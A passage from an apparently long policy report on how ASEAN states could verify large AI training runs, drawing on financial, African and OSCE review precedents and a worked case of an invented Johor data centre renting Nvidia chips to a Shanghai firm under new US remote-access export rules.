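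Members could probably use the formula to run joint tests of commercial AI models under the Digital Economy Framework Agreement. That agreement is an economic pact, so it would be hard to extend it to inspecting a data centre with military customers. A separate treaty that took effect after six or seven ratifications would be safer, because the states that joined could begin without the others' permission. The states that joined would still have to settle who could start an inspection and who would judge the result.

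### Routine visits by a technical office

The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 led ASEAN, China, Japan and South Korea to set up a network of emergency loans, which now amounts to $240 billion. Lenders wanted to know whether borrowers were likely to get into trouble, so in 2011 the governments opened the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO) in Singapore. It began as a private company and became an international organisation under its own treaty in 2016.

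AMRO's economists monitor each member's economy, visit its officials every year and report on the risks they find. Every member gets a visit, so nobody has to accuse a government of mismanagement to start one. AMRO kept its country reports confidential in its early years but now publishes many of them.

AMRO has yet to perform its hardest task, helping to check that a borrower keeps the conditions of its loan, because as of 2025 no member had ever drawn on the fund. A member can borrow only 40 per cent of its share without a programme from the International Monetary Fund. The lenders evidently still prefer an outside institution when a lot of money is at stake.

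An AI office could work similarly. Each year, its staff could use the same method to compare every member's chip imports, electricity use and declared training runs, and ask about any discrepancies. Members would first have to agree to supply the figures. AMRO's members had a strong reason to do so because they might one day need a loan, and an AI office would have to offer a comparable incentive. This could be faster approval of chip exports, if the supplier states agreed.

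### Voluntary reviews in Africa

The African Peer Review Mechanism, founded in 2003, examines how its members govern themselves. After joining, a state assesses itself. A team of outside experts then visits, consults widely and writes a report. The government may respond to the report but not rewrite it. The other members' leaders discuss the report with the head of state concerned, and it is supposed to become public six months later.

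Joining the African Union's review system is voluntary, so the Union did not need every state to accept reviews. By the early 2020s, more than 40 of its 55 members had joined, and about two dozen had completed a first review. The reviewed state largely controls the timing, though, because little can happen until it has assessed itself. Some states that joined waited more than ten years for a first review.

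The reports can be frank. The 2006 report on Kenya warned of ethnic divisions, and more than 1,000 people died in violence after the December 2007 election. The 2007 report on South Africa warned of hostility towards foreigners. The government rejected the warning, and attacks on migrants killed about 60 people the following year. Peer review can produce an accurate finding that the member under review dislikes, but it can't make that member act.

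A Lowy Institute article on ASEAN's AI policy proposes a regional review mechanism so that members apply their voluntary principles consistently. That would be a reasonable use of the African model. A review team could check whether a country's AI institute has trained staff and whether its companies know where to report an incident. Such a review would be useless for finding a secret training run, because a state hiding one could postpone the review.

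### Inquiries that a minority can start

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including the United States and Russia, and normally decides by consensus. In 1991 its members agreed by consensus on a procedure for human rights inquiries that can begin without further consensus.

The OSCE's *Moscow mechanism* lets a group of states open an inquiry into another state without its consent. A state first asks another to invite experts. If that state does not agree within ten days, or the visit does not settle the matter, the requesting state can send up to three rapporteurs with the support of five others. In particularly serious cases, a state with the support of nine others can skip the request. The requesting states choose one rapporteur from a standing list, the state under inquiry may choose another, and those two choose a third. None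 may come from the states concerned. The rapporteurs have two weeks to report and the state under inquiry then has two weeks to comment, after which every participating state receives the report. The requesting states pay for the inquiry.

The OSCE's human rights office, ODIHR, counts 17 uses of the Moscow Mechanism in *Human dimension mechanism*, ten of them since late 2018. Benedek (2025), in *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE*, explains that no state can block an inquiry at any stage. Benedek, who has served as a rapporteur, also describes the mechanism's weaknesses. Russia, Belarus and Turkmenistan refused to cooperate. If the accused state won't choose a rapporteur, the one chosen by the accusing states works alone. And because any state can veto a joint decision, the OSCE can rarely agree on what to do about a report.

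Individual states can still act on the findings. Benedek notes that after a 2020 report on Belarus, 19 states backed a group of organisations that collects evidence of abuses there for possible prosecutions.

The latest inquiry concerned Georgia. ODIHR's *OSCE’s Moscow Mechanism invoked* (2026) reports that 38 states had questioned its government in December 2024 and that the answers did not reassure them. On 29 January 2026, 23 states began an inquiry, which a single rapporteur, Patrycja Grzebyk, carried out. ODIHR published her report 42 days later, on 12 March. ODIHR's *Note Verbale* (2026) shows that Georgia did send comments. Grzebyk found "marked democratic backsliding", and 24 states asked Georgia to carry out her recommendations, according to JAMnews' *24 OSCE member states call on Georgia to implement 'Moscow Mechanism' recommendations* (2026).

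Ten of the OSCE's 57 states is about 18 per cent, equivalent to two of ASEAN's eleven. But the size of the minority may matter less than whether its members act together. In most of the OSCE's contested cases, at least ten states, and sometimes 45, jointly accused another, so no government had to take all the blame for the accusation. Under the Southeast Asian nuclear treaty, one state makes the request. An AI treaty could let several states sign a request jointly, or let a technical office send it.

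The mechanism is a weaker precedent for data centres than for human rights. A rapporteur whom Belarus keeps out can still interview exiles, study satellite images and use reports from local organisations, but AI inspectors kept outside a data centre could not tell what its chips had computed. Even Britain, which supported the mechanism, said in the *Interpretative Statements* on the 1991 agreement that it might have to refuse or restrict visits to particular places for reasons of public safety or national security.

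### What ASEAN could do without a new treaty

ASEAN AI SAFE, the voluntary 2025 network, could start running shared tests of AI models immediately, because members could choose whether to take part. They could translate one set of questions into their own languages and compare the results, much as the international network of government institutes has done. Singapore, which took part in those exercises, could teach the other members.

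The network could also pass on incident notices once members agreed on a form, a contact point and what would trigger a notice. Even voluntary notices would get governments used to telling each other bad news, which they did not do under the nuclear treaty.

A third task is to arrange visits at the host's invitation. Two of the earliest uses of the Moscow Mechanism were invited: Estonia asked for experts to compare its laws with international human rights norms in 1992, and Moldova asked for a similar study in 1993. A Southeast Asian government suspected of hiding a training run could likewise invite inspectors to clear its name, which would be fully compatible with non-interference. CADE notes that the declaration creating the network also provides for work with ASEAN's dialogue partners, which include the United States, China and Japan. A host could therefore ask for specialists from several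 of these partners.

None of these tasks would let anyone inspect an unwilling state; members would need a treaty for that. Kyle Dane Ballogan's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, published in Modern Diplomacy, notes that most ASEAN documents can't impose obligations unless members agree to them in a treaty, as they did for haze pollution. It proposed that the Philippines start work on a binding AI agreement in 2026 and that Singapore, as chair in 2027, finish it if necessary. The Manila summit produced no such agreement.

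An inspection treaty would have to require members to declare large training runs and consent in advance to visits. It would need a voting rule that excludes the accused state at every stage, including the decision on whether it committed a breach. It should also require the host to preserve its logs and, as the nuclear treaty does, protect inspectors from arrest. Members should write a new treaty rather than amend the nuclear one, because an amendment requires every party to be present and agree.

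### The states that would stay out

A treaty among willing states may leave out the ones that most need checking. The Philippines eventually joined ASEAN's treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone, but the main worry was the five recognised nuclear powers. By ASEAN's account, none of them has signed the treaty's protocol, which asks them not to use nuclear weapons against its members or within the zone. Their objections include the zone's coverage of disputed waters and possible limits on their ships. In 2023 ASEAN stopped insisting that all five sign together and agreed to explore letting any of them sign alone if it did so without reservations.

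An AI treaty in Southeast Asia would have the same gap, since it would not bind the United States or China. But it would bind the states where American and Chinese companies rent or build data centres, and inspectors could examine those sites whoever owned the chips. Of these precedents, AMRO has the best answer for a reluctant host, which is to attach a benefit to membership. For example, banks and cloud companies might prefer a country with inspected data centres. Such a benefit would not work on a state that makes its own chips and has decided to hide something.

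### Whether outsiders would look like agents

Outside inspectors can easily look like agents of a great power. When the inquiry into Georgia began, the Georgian politician Shalva Papuashvili mocked it as "a Russian mechanism", according to Caucasus Watch's *OSCE Activates the Moscow Mechanism* (2026). Nearly all the states that backed the inquiry were European, which made such attacks easier.

Citizenship rules help a little. The nuclear treaty excludes inspectors who are citizens of the accusing or accused state, and an AI treaty should also exclude citizens of the countries where the developer, the customer and the chip designer are based. The OSCE's list of experts goes further. Each state may name up to six experts, and any other state may object to two of them, who then can't work on cases about the objecting state without its consent. ASEAN's eleven members could list up to 66 people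 this way, if they could find that many with the right skills.

AMRO's example suggests that rivals can also share control. China and Japan each contribute 32 per cent of the emergency fund, and every director so far has been Chinese or Japanese, usually in turn. Neither country can easily claim that the office belongs to the other, although the arrangement is not neutral. ABACC, the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear agency, relies on a similar balance. An AI office in Southeast Asia could alternate American and Chinese deputies under a local director. However, both governments would have to want it to succeed, and smaller members might have little influence.

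### Whether small steps lead anywhere

Voluntary steps may never become binding. After more than twenty years, African peer review still cannot compel anyone. Starting with binding inspections can also fail. Members of the nuclear treaty accepted them at the outset but have apparently never requested one.

AMRO is the best evidence that an institution can grow. Asian governments began with bilateral loan agreements in 2000, pooled them in 2010, opened the office in 2011 and gave it a treaty in 2016. They did so after two recent financial crises and with their own money at risk. AI cooperation may also not speed up until there is an accident. Members of AI SAFE could reduce that danger by setting a deadline now, perhaps two years after the first shared tests, for either opening treaty negotiations or publishing their reasons for not doing so.

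## A worked case of a data centre in Malaysia with American chips and a Chinese customer

The data centre in this case is invented, but the rules that apply to it are real and mostly new. It is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. A Malaysian company owns the building and its 20,000 Nvidia chips. A Shanghai-based technology company rents all the chips to train a language model.

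The invented site closely resembles a real one in Malaysia, a data centre called A201. According to a New York Times investigation described in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’ list*, A201 will open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers for a Chinese technology company. The invented site's chips would cost $600 million at $30,000 each.

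### Why Chinese companies rent chips in Johor

Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and electricity. Many builders went to Johor instead. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). By November 2026 the country had approved 117 projects, and 55 were operating.

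American export controls added to the demand. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a rule of October 2023 stopped suppliers from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips therefore rented time on them in Southeast Asia. They had some reason to think this was legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that computing services fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

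Since July 2025, Malaysia has had its own rule requiring companies to get a permit and give 30 days' notice before they export American high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. The rule helps against smuggling but doesn't affect the hypothetical data centre, because its chips never leave Johor.

The government plans a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import. The chip count would cover only chips under American export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). If the Shanghai company also used 20,000 Huawei chips next door, the operator would have to disclose the electricity they used but not how many there were. The trade ministry does not yet know which operators have Chinese customers, and the bill will not reach parliament before 2027.

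### The American rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a lot of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

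The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because the bureau thinks traders are too likely to divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers report the shipments each month. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data centre in Johor with these chips more easily than a Malaysian company could.

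The limit for renting to Chinese companies is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. This is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If each chip at the invented site can perform 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, its TPP is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, and the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

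The Shanghai company rents almost 27 times that many. Splitting them among several buildings would not help, because linked sites count as one, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by the law firm Katten. Katten adds that if a data centre won't say who its customers are, its supplier must assume the worst unless it can resolve the doubt.

An exception covers systems that recommend products or posts, such as those used by online shops, but not anything that generates text or images. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a system qualifies.

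Sites that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The invented operator may have needed one even earlier, because the bureau maintains that its older rules required a licence where a Chinese company was the main user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements significant but contestable.

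Governments could also face penalties under the rule. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them or make chips harder for them to get. Malaysia told its operators to comply. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

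### Inspectors who already cross borders

American officials already inspect foreign companies under export-control law. In an *end-use check*, they visit a buyer to see whether it has the goods it ordered and is using them as promised. In the early 2020s the bureau completed more than 1,000 checks in most years, across all kinds of controlled products. In 2024 one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia.

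The officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the company's consent and usually the host government's. A company that refuses may lose access to American goods. Malaysia has no matching right to visit a data centre in Virginia.

China has accepted such visits, but under a 2004 understanding its commerce ministry arranges them and sends officials along, so it also controls the timing. Visits largely stopped during the pandemic. In October 2022 the bureau announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the company would go on a list of unverified buyers, and that after another 60 days it could go on the Entity List, which cuts companies off from most controlled American goods. Visits resumed, and in August 2023 the bureau took 27 Chinese organisations off the unverified list. China evidently will admit American inspectors when its companies gain from it. But 120 days is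 a long wait for AI, since the invented site could complete four-fifths of a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time.

American agents visited Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, with Singaporean law enforcement officers in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The United States did not blacklist the company until November 2026, about 17 months later. The invented site could finish three runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. Megaspeed says that it cooperated with the inspections and does lawful business. It has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). This suggests that the 2025 visit did not establish how many chips the company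 had and where they were.

Singapore allowed the visit although it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, a position its Ministry of Home Affairs restated in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Four months earlier, its police and customs had opened their own investigation into possible false declarations under Singapore law. The ministry complained that the United States had given this investigation little help (The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). If two friendly governments can share so little while investigating the same company, an agreement that includes China would have to specify who receives which records.

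Malaysia changed its position quickly under pressure. On 12 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). Twelve days later, after Washington had blacklisted Speedmatrix, Malaysia was preparing to tell every data centre not to serve the company (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

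### Locating a chip without a visit

A server in Singapore could test the invented site's chips every day by timing their replies. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, which is too far for a reply to arrive within 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replied faster than that could not be in China. A reply within one millisecond would still not show which country the chip was in, because the possible area would include Johor, Singapore and part of Indonesia. A chip would fail to answer in time if somebody had moved it to China or unplugged it, and an officer would then have a reason to visit.

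Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind. Beijing is likely to be suspicious of it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and cited calls in Washington for chips that report their location.

A location check would find nothing wrong in Johor, because all 20,000 chips are where they should be and the customer uses them from Shanghai.

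### The training run, day by day

Suppose the customer starts training on 1 December 2026. The site performs 20,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP a second, and the total passes these points:

| Day of the run | FLOP so far | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 0 | The rental is already far above the American licence limit |
| 2 | 10^24 | The run passes the ban that Scher and colleagues propose |
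| 15 | 10^25 | EU law presumes a systemic risk, if the company offers the model there |
| 79 | 5.4 × 10^25 | The American deadline for a licence arrives |
| 90 | 6.2 × 10^25 | A 90-day run would end here |
| 145 | 10^26 | The run reaches the limit in California's law and in the earlier examples |

The American limit restricts how much computing power a Chinese company can rent, whether or not it trains anything, while the FLOP thresholds apply to any company that completes a large enough training run. A customer with exactly 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

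If Washington refused a licence, the customer would have to stop on day 79, a little over halfway to 10^26 FLOP. For the rest of the case, suppose Washington grants one because the United States, China and Malaysia have agreed to declare any run planned to exceed that threshold and to let someone check.

### What each party would declare

The data centre's operator would list its chips by serial number and report its power use, the customer's name and ultimate parent, and the dates of the rental. In many real data centres, the operator couldn't do all of this. An analyst says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that operators that rent out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips, and most have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. The New York Times reported that at one site in Johor, the Malaysian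 company YTL owned the building, Speedmatrix operated the chips, and Alibaba used them. Whoever owns or operates the chips should therefore also have a duty to declare.

Malaysia would declare the site, the imported chips and the planned run. The United States would declare how many chips it had licensed for the site, which Malaysia's import figure should match. China would declare that one of its companies was training a large model abroad, state the expected FLOP, and confirm the final figure.

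The customer could keep its code, training data, methods and model weights secret, but it would have to show who owns it, when it used the chips and how much computation it did, and hand over a fingerprint of the finished weights. It should also keep the training run's records in Johor. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, so inspectors might be unable to get records kept in Shanghai.

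The three governments could still miss a training run that moved between countries. Suppose the customer trains a model for 90 days in Johor, then copies the unfinished model to a similar site in Thailand and trains it there for another 55. The Johor part uses 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the Thai part 3.8 × 10^25. Together they make 10^26, but neither host has seen a run that large. Declarations should therefore count all the compute used to train a model, including any used before it arrived, and a fingerprint of the model taken at each move would link the parts of the run.

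### When the records do not match

Suppose the site's power meter shows a steady 20 megawatts for 150 days. The customer says that it trained for 90 of them and used the chips to answer users' questions for the other 60. The total available is

20,000 × 150 = 3 million chip-days,

slightly more than the 2.9 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs. If the customer was in fact training all along, it has broken the agreement.

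Inspectors would first ask for the logs from the disputed 60 days, because the chip count and total power use can't settle the question. They could then check the network traffic, since chips that were answering users would have exchanged data with them throughout. They could also have a trusted computer repeat a sample of the training, and interview the operator's engineers, who work in Malaysia and have less to fear from Beijing than the customer's staff.

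Under the present American rule, the Commerce Department alone would judge the answer. It could blacklist the operator without proving anything to Malaysia or China. Malaysian officials could prosecute only if the customer or operator had broken Malaysian law, which so far does not require anyone to declare a training run.

### Three ways to organise the checks

| | American checks alone | Malaysian checks shared with both powers | A regional team |
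|---|---|---|---|
| What they would detect | Missing chips and hidden Chinese owners | Missing chips and undeclared training at the site | The same, plus runs split among member states |
| Cost to Malaysia's autonomy | High | Low | Moderate, and its neighbours pay it too |
| Would China accept them? | Almost certainly not | Possibly, with limits on how Washington uses the findings | Possibly, with a balanced choice of inspectors |

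The great advantage of American checks is that they already exist. The bureau knows who bought the chips, and a licence could require the operator to keep logs. If 5 per cent of the chips had disappeared, random checks on about 60 would probably reveal it. But the officers visit to enforce American export law, so an operator that honestly declares a Chinese customer may get into trouble for it, which gives companies a reason to hide customers behind resellers. Malaysia would also have an American agency deciding who may rent computers in Johor, and China would get no information about American laboratories in return.

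Malaysian inspectors would have clearer authority and could visit more often. Johari has said that American authorities can ask his government to confirm what is in a data centre. Malaysia could send Washington and Beijing the same report on the same day, so that neither could claim the other had received a better version. Washington would worry that Malaysia might be lenient with the industry, since data centres made up 35 per cent of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. Malaysia could address that concern by letting American and Chinese specialists choose some of the records to recheck.

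China would probably want the United States to guarantee that it would not use declarations to blacklist honest customers. Washington would find that difficult to promise, because Congress might object to protecting a company that the export rules are meant to restrict. A licence approving this customer for this run would be easier to defend than a general amnesty.

A regional team would be the best of the three at finding split runs. Four of the five countries named in the American rule are members of ASEAN, and Chinese companies could easily move work among them. Those four could agree to inspect one another and offer Washington the results. They have good reason to, because the bureau considers a country's export controls and cooperation when deciding on licences. The team could settle a disputed finding by a vote that excluded Malaysia and the accuser. It still could not track a model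 that was moved from Johor on day 90 and finished its training in China, unless China let someone check the rest of the training.

No such team exists, and four governments would need time to agree on one. Malaysia can start sooner by changing its planned law. The bill could cover every advanced chip regardless of origin, and require chip owners to name the final user and keep records of any large training run at the site. It could also let officials invite foreign inspectors, beginning with neighbours that offer Malaysia the same access.
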